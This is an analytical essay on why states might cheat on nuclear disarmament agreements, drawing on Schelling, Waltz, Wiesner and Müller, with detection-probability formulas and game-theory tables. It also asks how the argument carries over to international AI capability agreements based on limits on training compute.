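# Cheating incentives in nuclear arms control and whether the argument applies to AI capability agreements

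## What do arms control agreements limit, and what would an AI capability agreement limit?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states own, build, test or deploy. Nuclear weapons have been their main subject. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with rules for checking compliance and notes over fifty years of international experience in applying those rules.

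Every party to an agreement limiting weapons or AI faces a temptation to cheat, which is what it expects to gain by secretly breaking the agreement, minus the resources the violation takes and what it would lose if caught. Some nuclear strategists argue that this temptation would defeat an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons, because a few hidden bombs are worth most when nobody else has any. Others now apply the same reasoning to AI capability agreements, which are agreements between states to limit how capable their AI systems may become, either directly or by limiting computing power. Both arguments depend on what is counted under an agreement and who counts it.

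### Zero, caps and nonproliferation

A zero agreement requires every party to give up all weapons of a given kind. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the June 1991 deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a banned missile, which Russia denied.

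The INF Treaty banned one class of missile but left both powers with thousands of warheads on other launchers. No nuclear-armed state has joined an agreement banning all nuclear weapons. The nearest global precedent is the ban on chemical weapons. In July 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2023) confirmed the destruction of the last munition from the stockpiles declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors can watch a state destroy the weapons it declares, but finding undeclared weapons is much harder.

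A cap allows a limited amount of the thing controlled. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that entered into force in 2011, capped strategic (long-range) forces. Each side could have 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* sets out the counting rules, which were based on what an inspector could see. A heavy bomber counted as one warhead even though it could carry 16 to 20, because both air forces normally keep bomber weapons in storage and an inspector would find an empty aircraft. Warheads in storage did not count at all. The limit of 800 was meant to prevent breakout, a rapid move, secret or open, to acquire what an agreement forbids before others can respond. Without it, either side could have kept a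 large reserve of empty launchers and loaded them in a crisis.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, then proposed in September 2025 that both sides observe the central limits for one more year, but the United States did not respond. No treaty has replaced New START, according to Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement included no steps toward limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A cap on all three countries would have to account for very unequal stockpiles. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than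 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

Nonproliferation agreements try to stop a weapon from spreading to states that lack it. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A member may therefore lawfully build up considerable latent capability, meaning the people, knowledge, materials and facilities that would let a state quickly build what a treaty forbids. By Baker's count, nonproliferation treaties bar all but ten of the world's states from having nuclear weapons.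 Five of the ten are the NPT's recognised nuclear powers, and the other five belong to no such treaty.

### Two kinds of nuclear verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing, and verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping its obligations. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), James McKeon and the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda distinguish verification inside a state from verification between states. They observe that people who apply nuclear history to AI often switch between the two without noticing.

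The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the checks inside states. A government under full safeguards, as the agency calls its inspection system, declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure the material, compare the layout of the plant with its design documents, and install seals and cameras. They are looking for diversion, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the removal of material from peaceful activities for use in nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors can find diversion without uncovering a weapons programme.

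The IAEA also looks for sites that a government never declared, relying partly on tips from national intelligence services. According to its glossary, absolute assurance is impossible. The agency instead offers credible assurance, and the risk of early detection provides some deterrence. The agency cannot punish states itself, but if its board concludes that a state has broken the rules, the board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

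Verification between states is different because the inspectors work for the rival and inspect weapons. Under the INF Treaty, each side's inspectors first took an inventory of the other's missiles, then made up to 20 short-notice visits a year during the first three years. Each side also kept a permanent post outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Up to 30 inspectors lived at each post, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and checked vehicles leaving the plant.

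New START had lighter verification, with 18 inspections a year and no permanent posts. On some visits inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, the shells that each protect one warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. The host could cover them to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled intercontinental missile left Votkinsk, so the United States knew when to watch by satellite. Each government judged the other's compliance itself, with no ruling from an outside agency, and took its complaints to a joint commission that decided by consensus.

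Some verification doesn't require site visits. Nuclear test bans limit an activity, the test explosion, and an international network of about 300 sensor stations monitors for the waves and airborne particles that an explosion produces.

An AI capability agreement would probably need checks on both companies and governments. Private companies train most of the leading models, so a government that signed would have to monitor its own companies, much as the IAEA monitors civilian reactors. The other signatories would then have to check that both the companies and the government were complying, since the government might have projects of its own.

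### Why inspectors count plutonium and uranium

A nuclear bomb needs conventional explosives, electronics and some means of delivery, but the hardest part to obtain is the fissile material, whose atoms split in an explosive chain reaction. The two main kinds are plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Reactors produce plutonium inside their fuel, and a chemical plant then separates it out. Enrichment plants make highly enriched uranium by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under one percent in natural uranium to 20 percent or more. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) calls these materials the key ingredients in nuclear weapons. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without them, and they can be weighed, so a state that can account for all its fissile material has come close to showing that it has no secret bomb.

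The IAEA counts nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The uranium figure counts only the uranium-235, so the total weight of uranium depends on its enrichment. It is about 28 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment and 125 kilograms at 20 percent.

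These numbers are working conventions. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) warns against the common belief that they are the minimum needed for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Inspectors have to visit often enough that nobody could remove a significant quantity between visits. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would roughly double the number of inspections. The IAEA is already short of money, so any revision is a political matter.

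The timetable also depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days starting from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and three to twelve months starting from low-enriched uranium. In both cases it assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else.

### What goes into a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how a program responds to its input. Developers start with random weights and train the model on enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and later on tasks to attempt. After each batch, the training process adjusts the weights slightly to improve the results.

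Training a large model takes specialised chips that can each do a huge number of simple calculations at once. Developers install thousands of them in data centres, which have the power supply, cooling and fast internal connections the chips need to work together on one job. Training a model from start to finish is called a training run, and it can last for months.

The usual measure of a training run is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed. This is calculated by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the length of the run. The Nvidia H100, whose speed analysts use to count other chips in "H100-equivalents", can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the kind of arithmetic that training uses. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of top speed would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations.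 So would 2,500 of them running for 360 days, if the work could be divided among them equally well. A limit on chips therefore does not by itself limit the operations in a run, because a developer can use fewer chips for longer.

Compute is the closest thing AI has to fissile material, though the likeness is loose. It depends on chips, which inspectors could in principle count, and training frontier models takes a great deal of it. Baker limits his analysis of AI treaties to training on very large numbers of specialised chips, because verification looks relatively tractable there.

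One problem with limiting only the number of operations in a training run is that what a model can do also depends on how much compute is used to run it. A finished model is a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can copy it and run it. They can then get better results from the same weights by letting the model work longer on a problem or by running many copies in parallel.

Researchers also keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute, a run that took 10,000 chips now takes 1,000, and a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations allows a much more capable model than the negotiators had in mind. Baker proposes changing the compute threshold as methods improve, so that it still covers the risky runs. That may be right, but the parties would often have to renegotiate the central number in the agreement. By contrast,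 the IAEA has kept its figure of 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium since its first safeguards glossary in 1980.

### Forms an AI capability agreement could take

Four forms cover most of the ground.

- A ban on superintelligence would forbid everyone to build AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work, which makes it a zero agreement about something that no state is known to have.
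- A pause would stop the training of more capable models for a fixed period, or until the parties agree to resume.
- A cap on training compute would permit training runs up to a stated number of operations and forbid larger ones.
- Advance notice would oblige each party to tell the others before it starts a training run above a stated size.

Notice alone, like the 48-hour warnings from Votkinsk, limits nothing, but it lets the other side know where to look and gives it time to object. Baker describes a stricter version in which a high-risk run could not begin until an independent safety auditor had approved it. He also gives an example of a rule on capability itself, under which training must stop once a model reaches a certain score on an objective test of cyberattack skill. Such a rule would not go out of date when methods improve, but inspectors would have to test the model rather than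 just count chips. Wasil and colleagues list more ambitious designs, including a joint international project to carry out certain kinds of advanced AI development.

After the Shenzhen summit, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no AI capability agreement of any of these forms is in force between states.

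## Why would cheating pay most when everyone else has no nuclear weapons?

A state that secretly keeps ten nuclear bombs gains little if its rival openly has several hundred, because the rival could answer any attack with a much larger one. If the rival has none, the state can threaten the rival's cities and armies until the rival builds its own bombs. Hiding ten bombs therefore gives a state a far greater advantage under an agreement that bans nuclear weapons than under one that limits their number.

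This worry affected policy early in the Cold War. In 1954 Britain and France proposed a treaty that would prohibit nuclear weapons and convert existing stocks to peaceful use. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of it, including limits on the size of armies and the stage at which the nuclear ban would begin. The Western powers withdrew the plan later that year. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer on the US President's Science Advisory Committee, called the failure to agree "a great tragedy". He wrote in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, that the plan was withdrawn because some American experts had come to fear that nobody could solve the problem of hidden stockpiles.

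### From a hidden bomb to a rearmament race

The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of deterrence theory, took up the problem in a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", and returned to it in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), after President Obama had committed the United States to seeking such a world. Schelling thought large cuts in the American and Russian arsenals made sense, but he complained that none of the advocates of abolition had explained why a world with no nuclear weapons would be safer than one with some.

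Schelling doubted that inspectors could find hidden material. He wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that a government could sink it in a well, where the water would hide its radiation. The 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity would fill only about half a litre as solid metal. Schelling thought that only the fear of a whistle-blower could make a government doubt that it would succeed.

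The United States and Russia would find hiding easiest, because they have produced so much. Wiesner reported in 1960 that physical measurements of past production would leave an uncertainty of 50 to 500 large weapons. Much later, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly estimated that even thorough checks would leave several hundred bombs' worth of uncertainty, enough for either country to hide at least several dozen. The Center argues, however, that openness and time could reduce this uncertainty.

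A "responsible" government, Schelling continues, would make sure it had fissile material available for a crisis or a war, and must at least assume that other responsible governments will do the same. It needs no evidence of cheating to assume this, because it knows how easily it could keep something back itself and can't rule out that its rivals have done so.

Even a state that hid nothing would keep its latent capability. Schelling preferred to ask how many weapons a country could produce, of what explosive power and by what date, and thought it a mistake to ask simply whether it "has" the bomb. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons. India, which has already made nuclear weapons, might need a few weeks or less to make them again, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. A zero agreement could lengthen these times but could not make rearmament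 impossible. Schelling points out that no country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet one of the countries at war invented, built and used them before the war ended.

Schelling then imagines a major war breaking out, or seeming about to, among countries that have all disarmed. Each government must expect the others to start rearming, so each starts at once. The first to finish a few bombs could destroy its rivals' laboratories and stores of material while it went on building, and demand surrender. It could threaten a nuclear attack unless they stopped work and let its inspectors, or its saboteurs, search freely. It could also try to kill the enemy's leaders. Schelling remarks that all of these acts would be in self-defence. He allows that all sides might instead agree on a crash programme to build small deterrent forces, and use the inspectors already in place to keep them small. But he expects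 the urge to strike first to dominate. He writes that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", with former nuclear powers keeping plans for rearmament on a hair trigger.

This race can begin without anyone cheating in peacetime. A hidden bomb gives the cheater a head start, whose value depends on how quickly the others could catch up. If they need six weeks rather than two years, the cheater has only six weeks in which it alone can make nuclear threats. The latent capability that makes disarmament fragile therefore also limits the reward for cheating, and Schelling himself mentions that former nuclear powers might deter one another by promising to match any rearmament promptly. His pessimism holds only if a handful of bombs is enough to stop rivals from rearming during that short period. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replies that Schelling overrates what a handful could do.

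### Why Waltz expected sensible leaders to cheat

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who credited nuclear weapons with keeping the peace between the great powers, put the case more bluntly in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* He argues that if world leaders agreed to go to zero, a nuclear country with sensible leaders would "cheat". Warheads are small and light enough for a van or a small boat to carry one across a border or into a harbour. Nobody could police or enforce a ban, so some countries would be tempted to break it, and because some might cheat, all would have a strong incentive to. If a state later believed its existence was in danger, countries would scramble to rearm. On this point Waltz quotes Schelling's 1962 article: "Short of universal brain surgery, nothing can erase the memory of weapons".

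Waltz also gives a reason to cheat that comes from the United States' dominance in conventional forces. He thought other states could not build a conventional defence against it, and that only nuclear weapons could dissuade it from imposing its will on them. A government that feared an American invasion would therefore want a few bombs even if it knew that every other country had disarmed. The United States would have less to gain from cheating, since its conventional forces would count for more in a world without nuclear weapons.

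No two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war, but Waltz overstates this record when he bases his confidence on the claim that such states have never fought one another. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. The argument about cheating depends less on whether nuclear weapons keep the peace than on whether leaders believe the weapons protect them. Waltz shows that leaders have reason to believe this, but he gives no example in his essay of a government that signed a disarmament agreement and secretly kept its bombs.

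### Why small numbers are unstable

Waltz did not object to small arsenals as such. He expected relations between the great powers to stay the same as long as each side kept a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after being attacked. The problem arises when arsenals shrink below that level. The political scientist Charles Glaser wrote about it in *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited* (2008), which Schelling names as one of the few works to openly question the goal of zero nuclear weapons. The fewer weapons an agreement allows, the more a given number of hidden ones changes the balance.

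In one example, Wiesner supposes that a missile has an even chance of destroying the protected missile it is aimed at. Two such missiles aimed at the same target would have a 75 percent chance of destroying it, and four would have about 94 percent.

Suppose an agreement lets two states keep 200 missiles each at fixed sites, and one state hides 50 more. If it attacked with only its 200 legal missiles, about 100 of its rival's would survive on average. If it also used the hidden 50, about 88 would survive, still enough for a catastrophic reply. Under a limit of 10 missiles each, an attack with only the legal missiles would leave about 5 survivors. With the hidden 50, the attacker could aim six missiles at each target and would have roughly an 85 percent chance of destroying all ten. If the agreement banned nuclear weapons entirely, the cheater would have no missiles to destroy and no nuclear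 reply to fear. Real forces are harder to attack, because missiles misfire and some targets move. Wiesner warned that such calculations depend heavily on accuracy figures, which are hard to get and dangerous to trust.

Wiesner argued that the smallest safe deterrent force depends on how many missiles a rival could hide without much danger of discovery. Better inspection reduces that number, and so reduces the force each side needs. He suggested starting with 100 to 400 large weapons on each side and modest inspection, then cutting further as confidence grew. He estimated that an attacker would need about 1,000 missiles to have a 90 percent chance of cutting a well-protected force of 200 down to 10, and inspectors could fairly easily notice a build-up of that size. In the same issue of the journal, *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) also argued for making retaliatory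 forces more secure instead of removing them.

Wiesner still wanted total disarmament, but he placed it in the last phase of his plan, once inspectors had proved themselves and an international force was strong enough to outweigh a cheater.

In 1961 Wiesner turned the rule into a graph, now known as the Wiesner curve. The physicist Allan Krass describes it in SIPRI's *The politics of verification* (1985). Over time, the number of legal weapons falls. The uncertainty that each side can accept about the other's stock falls too, and the amount of inspection rises. Wiesner stopped the graph at a small remaining force. Krass extends it to zero, where the acceptable uncertainty would also be about zero and the inspection "intolerably high". The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman similarly remark that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

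Inspectors also find large violations much more easily than small ones. Wiesner noted that a search does not have to find every hidden missile, as long as it would probably find one or a few if there were a substantial number. Suppose inspectors search a tenth of all hiding places, chosen at random. They have a 10 percent chance of finding a single hidden missile, a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of five kept in different places, and a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one of fifty. A state trying to overcome a large legal arsenal would have to hide many weapons and run the higher risk of detection. Under a zero agreement, a few hidden weapons would be enough, and the state could keep them all in one place.

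Krass thinks the curve is misleading. Both superpowers' arsenals had grown substantially since 1961, which by Wiesner's logic should have made verification less demanding, yet governments demanded stricter verification. This is weak evidence against the curve, because the curve describes how much inspection a reduction would need, and governments sometimes demand inspection for other reasons. Krass himself reports that President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and that the chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known the Soviets would probably refuse.

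Krass's other, better objection is that the curve assumes the two sides distrust each other as much at the end of disarmament as at the beginning. Countries that had come down from thousands of weapons to a few dozen would have spent years keeping their promises, and might reasonably demand less proof. But Krass also observes that détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight, so a government considering zero has to ask what its inspectors could find when relations are bad as well as when they are good.

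### When does cheating pay?

A simple inequality puts the pieces together. A state considering whether to keep secret weapons expects to profit if

(1 − p)G > pL + c

Here p is the chance that others catch the cheating state in time to respond, G is what the state gains if they do not, L is what it loses if they do, and c is the cost of building, keeping and hiding the weapons. G, L and c are all measured relative to what the state would have had by complying. The state gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, but it pays c either way.

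Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the chance of detection at which cheating stops paying:

p* = (G − c)/(G + L)

Inspectors deter the state from cheating if their chance of catching it in time is higher than p*. The table gives p* for invented numbers. Only the ratios between these numbers affect p*, so their units don't matter.

| Situation | G | L | c | Detection needed (p*) |
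|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has a survivable arsenal | 10 | 50 | 5 | 8% |
| Rival has no weapons | 100 | 50 | 5 | 63% |
| Rival has no weapons, heavier penalty | 100 | 100 | 5 | 48% |
| Rival has no weapons, costlier hiding | 100 | 50 | 20 | 53% |
| Rival has no weapons, lighter penalty | 100 | 20 | 5 | 79% |

With the penalty and the cost unchanged, disarming the rival raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from about 8 percent to about 63 percent. The difference in how much inspectors must search is even larger. Suppose a cheater would gain 10 against a survivable arsenal by hiding fifty missiles, all in different places. Inspectors could then reach an 8 percent chance of detection by searching fewer than one in 500 of the possible hiding places. If a cheater would gain 100 under a zero agreement by hiding five bombs in a single place, inspectors would have to search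 63 percent of the hiding places.

The penalty may also shrink when everyone disarms, because other countries might hesitate to sanction or attack a state they have just discovered is the only one with nuclear weapons. If L falls from 50 to 20, the required probability of detection rises to 79 percent. The probability p counts only discoveries that leave time for a response, so it excludes cases where inspectors learn of the bombs on the day the owner threatens to use them.

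Where possible, raising the cost of keeping hidden weapons is an efficient way to deter cheating. Starting from G = 100, L = 50 and c = 5, one extra unit of cost lowers the required detection probability by about 0.67 percentage points, while one extra unit of penalty lowers it by about 0.42. Cost has the larger effect because the cheater always bears it, but bears the penalty only if caught. If the cost is as large as the gain, the state has no reason to cheat even without inspections. That could easily happen when the rival has a survivable arsenal, because the gain is then small. If it were 10, a cost of 10 would cancel it.

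The contents of c depend on where the weapons come from. A country that already has an arsenal could leave some bombs off its declaration, and it would have paid to build them long before. It would still need a secure store, guards, and technicians who could maintain the bombs in secret. Many designs use tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by half in about twelve years, so the country would have to replenish it. It would also need a missile, an aircraft or other means of delivery, and crews who had trained without attracting attention. It would risk an accident or a theft that it could not openly investigate.

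A country with no arsenal would have to pay for much more, including a secret reactor and separation plant or a secret enrichment plant. These are expensive and far easier to find than a finished bomb, so c and p would both be higher. The inequality is therefore least reassuring about the existing nuclear powers, which would have to agree to abolition. The risk that an insider reveals the program belongs in p, and the sanctions that would follow belong in L, so adding either to c would count it twice.

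### Cheating for gain and cheating from fear

The inequality assumes that states cheat to gain an advantage. In his essay, Waltz expected some states to cheat because they were tempted, and the rest because others might cheat. Schelling's responsible government has the second motive. It keeps plutonium in case its rivals have kept some, and might gladly give it up if it could be sure they had none. Two small games show how the difference between these motives affects what inspectors have to achieve.

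In both games, countries A and B have signed an agreement to have no nuclear weapons, and each either complies or hides bombs. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's, with higher numbers better. In the version driven by gain, each country most wants to be the only one with bombs.

| Gain | B complies | B hides bombs |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A hides bombs** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

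If B complies, A gets a payoff of 4 by hiding bombs and 3 by complying. If B hides bombs, A gets 2 by hiding them and 1 by complying. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both cheat and get 2, although both would have got 3 by complying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a country that is certain of its rival's honesty still prefers to cheat. Inspection helps if it makes cheating risky enough that the expected payoff from cheating a compliant rival falls below 3.

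In the version driven by fear, each country likes mutual disarmament best, and wants bombs only as insurance.

| Fear | B complies | B hides bombs |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A hides bombs** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by complying if B complies, and by hiding bombs if B hides them. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, one in which both countries comply and one in which both cheat. Two countries that want to keep the agreement may both break it because neither can be sure the other will comply.

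If A thinks the chance that B is cheating is q, it expects 4 − 3q from complying and 3 − q from hiding bombs, so complying is better as long as q is below one half. But being the only country without nuclear weapons could be far worse than the 1 in the table suggests. If that outcome is worth −7, A complies only when it thinks the chance of cheating is below 10 percent. A cap that leaves both countries with survivable arsenals reduces the fear of being cheated as well as the gain from cheating, since an honest country loses little if its rival hides a few extra missiles. If complying while B cheats is then worth 1.9, A complies unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above 91 percent.

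American and Soviet negotiators in the 1950s had roughly this disagreement. By Wiesner's account, the Western side held that a disarmed world without an international force would be unstable, because one country could build a dangerous nuclear force before the others reacted. The Soviet side replied that agreements work only if the large nations prefer them to an arms race, and that nations with this preference will keep them. The Soviet reply describes an assurance game, and it would be correct if both sides had those preferences and each knew that the other did. Wiesner had some sympathy with it, since he found it hard to believe that a nation would give up much of a force it had worked hard to create and then restart the arms race. His objection doesn't apply to Schelling's scenario, because the race there starts when war seems near and governments no longer expect the agreement to hold.

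A report that a rival has truly given up its last bomb should reassure a frightened government, but it also gives an ambitious one more reason to cheat, because a hidden bomb would now be worth more. Inspectors need only a good chance of catching the ambitious government to deter it. Reassuring the frightened one is harder, because they have to show that its rivals are honest. Krass points out that evidence can prove a violation, but no amount of evidence can prove that there isn't one somewhere else.

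Closer inspection may not even reassure the government doing the inspecting. Krass describes an experiment in which students each supervised two workers and could watch one closely but not the other. Both workers produced the same amount. When asked which worker needed closer watching in future, almost all the supervisors chose the one they had already been watching, apparently suspecting that this worker had performed only because of the supervision. Supervising small tasks is very different from monitoring another country's plutonium, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a record of passed inspections would persuade a government that its rival would behave as well without inspectors.

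The weak state in Waltz's essay fears a conventional invasion, so reassurance that its rivals have no hidden bombs would help it least. It wants nuclear weapons even when every rival has honestly disarmed, so its choices look like those in the gain table, although its purpose is defensive. Nuclear inspectors could make it more likely to be caught, but to remove its reason for cheating, other countries would have to limit the conventional forces it fears or give it a security guarantee that it believed.

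## Does the argument hold for nuclear weapons themselves?

In Schelling's nervous world, governments keep their present rivalries and lose only their nuclear weapons. The political scientist Harald Müller, in *Icon off the mark* (2017), doubts that such a world could come about. He argues that governments that still thought a major war likely, and nuclear weapons essential to surviving it, would stop cutting their arsenals at perhaps 50, 100 or several hundred weapons. Governments would go to zero only in small steps, each leaving them at least as secure as before. By the time they got there, they would have dealt with their main disputes, grown used to close inspection, and come to care more about keeping new countries from getting the bomb than about outmanoeuvring one another.

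Müller's objection works well against Schelling's picture of the day after disarmament. It works less well against Schelling's picture of a later crisis, because relations between great powers can sour after an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons, and the agreement would have to survive that. In *Enforcing the Rules in a Nuclear Weapon Free World*, Müller (2011) could still write that the great powers were not entangled in deadly rivalries. In *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) described great powers that were racing to arm and, in a few cases, making nuclear threats.

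### Could a state hide a usable arsenal?

The plutonium in Schelling's example would fit in a refrigerator, but Müller points out that a government would want guards and fences to protect it from thieves, and inspectors could look for these. To turn the material into weapons quickly, the government would also need specialists who practised the job in suitable buildings, since otherwise they might fail when the weapons were needed. Müller expects inspectors in a disarmed world to have much wider rights of access than today's inspectors, because states would not have given up their weapons without those rights.

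Finished bombs need still more people. Besides technicians and delivery crews, there must be a chain of command to pass orders to the people who hold the bombs and to prevent unauthorised orders. Every new president or prime minister has to learn the secret, and any of them might end the programme or expose it.

How long such a secret lasts depends largely on how many people share it. If n people know, and each has the same small chance r of revealing it in any year, independently of the rest, the chance that it survives t years is

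(1 − r)^(nt)

If r is one in a thousand, a conspiracy of 20 people has about an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years, and one of 200 has about a 14 percent chance. Schelling has the small group in mind and Müller the large one. A government can keep the conspiracy close to the smaller size by hiding only material and leaving its specialists in ordinary jobs until a crisis, but that gives it only a head start on rearmament, not a ready arsenal.

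That head start also shrinks over decades. Perkovich and Acton (2009), in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, cite research by sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi on "tacit" knowledge, which people cannot fully write down. Even with computer-controlled tools, making some bomb components takes highly skilled machinists, who learn on the job. If a generation of them died without training successors, others would have to rediscover the skill.

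Perkovich and Acton also discuss ways to make exposure more likely. Governments could make it an international crime to help spread nuclear weapons, and each could require its citizens to report violations to an international body. Obeying such a reporting law would be far riskier in a police state than in a democracy, so the law would expose cheating mainly in democracies.

Other facts favour Schelling. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution who supports abolition with conditions, notes in *Thinking About Global Zero* (2010) that detectors pick up well-shielded fissile material only within a few dozen metres. A state can also hide enrichment plants fairly well. Even inspectors with the right to search suspect sites need someone to tell them where to look, and O'Hanlon thinks the odds of a timely tip are modest at best.

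Inspectors who watched a state dismantle its warheads could still miss plutonium removed beforehand. Perkovich and Acton describe the leading method for confirming that a sealed container holds a real warhead. A detector measures the radiation, and a filter called an information barrier reduces the result to a green or red light, so that inspectors learn nothing secret about the design. A green light might mean that the container holds at least a certain mass of plutonium. If that threshold were 3 kilograms and each warhead originally held 4, the state could remove a kilogram from each and still get a green light. Eight warheads would yield 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. Inspectors could not set the threshold at the true mass, because nuclear powers keep that figure secret.

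Bollfrass argues that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon. Those are also the two countries whose honesty others would worry about most. Müller's conditions for eliminating nuclear weapons include a complete register of warheads and fissile material in which everybody has high confidence. Neither country can supply one while its past production remains uncertain by hundreds of bombs' worth of material. Schelling therefore has the better argument about leftover material, although Müller has the better one about ready arsenals.

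### What could a few hidden bombs achieve?

Bollfrass thinks Schelling's larger mistake is to suppose that a country with a handful of bombs could dictate to everyone else. Following the writer Ward Wilson, he argues that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, Union troops burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the war ended only when they had surrounded the Confederate armies. A few nuclear bombs are not much use for defeating armies. Bollfrass also expects the countries of a disarmed world to have agreed in advance on a swift conventional response to any violation.

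Not being able to test hidden bombs is a smaller handicap than it seems, though it might make a cheater doubt that they would work. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and South Africa later built six uranium bombs without a nuclear test. A former nuclear power could keep bombs of a type it had already tested many times, and its enemies would have to plan as though the bombs worked.

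The value of a few bombs depends on what their owner wants. Five bombs would not be enough to defeat a large country's army and occupy its territory. Deterring a large country from invading is much easier, because the owner only has to make the invasion look too dangerous. Perkovich and colleagues write that North Korea's leaders fear the United States and South Korea might remove them if they had no nuclear force that could survive an attack. Waltz's weak state is in the same position. Bollfrass's reply is therefore persuasive about a cheater who hopes to rule the world, but not very persuasive about one who only wants to prevent an invasion.

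The political scientist Scott Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, expects that after disarmament other countries would react more firmly to the discovery of cheating than they do now. Leaders with large arsenals can be complacent about a new nuclear state because they trust their own weapons to deter it. Without those weapons, even a small violation would threaten them. Sagan credits this argument to Charles Glaser, who also wrote about the instability of small numbers. If the argument is right, disarmament would raise the penalty for cheating, L, as well as the gain, G.

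Whether L rises depends on what the other states discover. If they find a half-built enrichment plant, they have good reason to attack or blockade it and no nuclear retaliation to fear, but they may be too frightened to act if they find finished bombs. A former nuclear power that hides part of its old arsenal has finished bombs from the start, so Sagan's argument is weakest for this violation, which is the one that worries Schelling most.

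Past enforcement is not reassuring. Müller observes that the UN Security Council took only inconclusive action against North Korea and Iran. Where international action stopped or reversed a weapons programme, as in Iraq in 1991 and Libya in 2003, he thinks this was a side benefit of pressure that governments applied for other reasons.

He proposes a layered system in which the IAEA would determine that a state was seeking nuclear weapons and was dangerously close to getting them. That finding would immediately give other states the right to act in self-defence while the Security Council met. If a veto blocked the council, the UN General Assembly would hold an emergency meeting. Global limits on conventional forces would leave groups of states able to strike a small nuclear complex, but unable to mount a devastating offensive. Those limits address Waltz's problem, since the forces that could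 punish a cheater also make weak states want the bomb.

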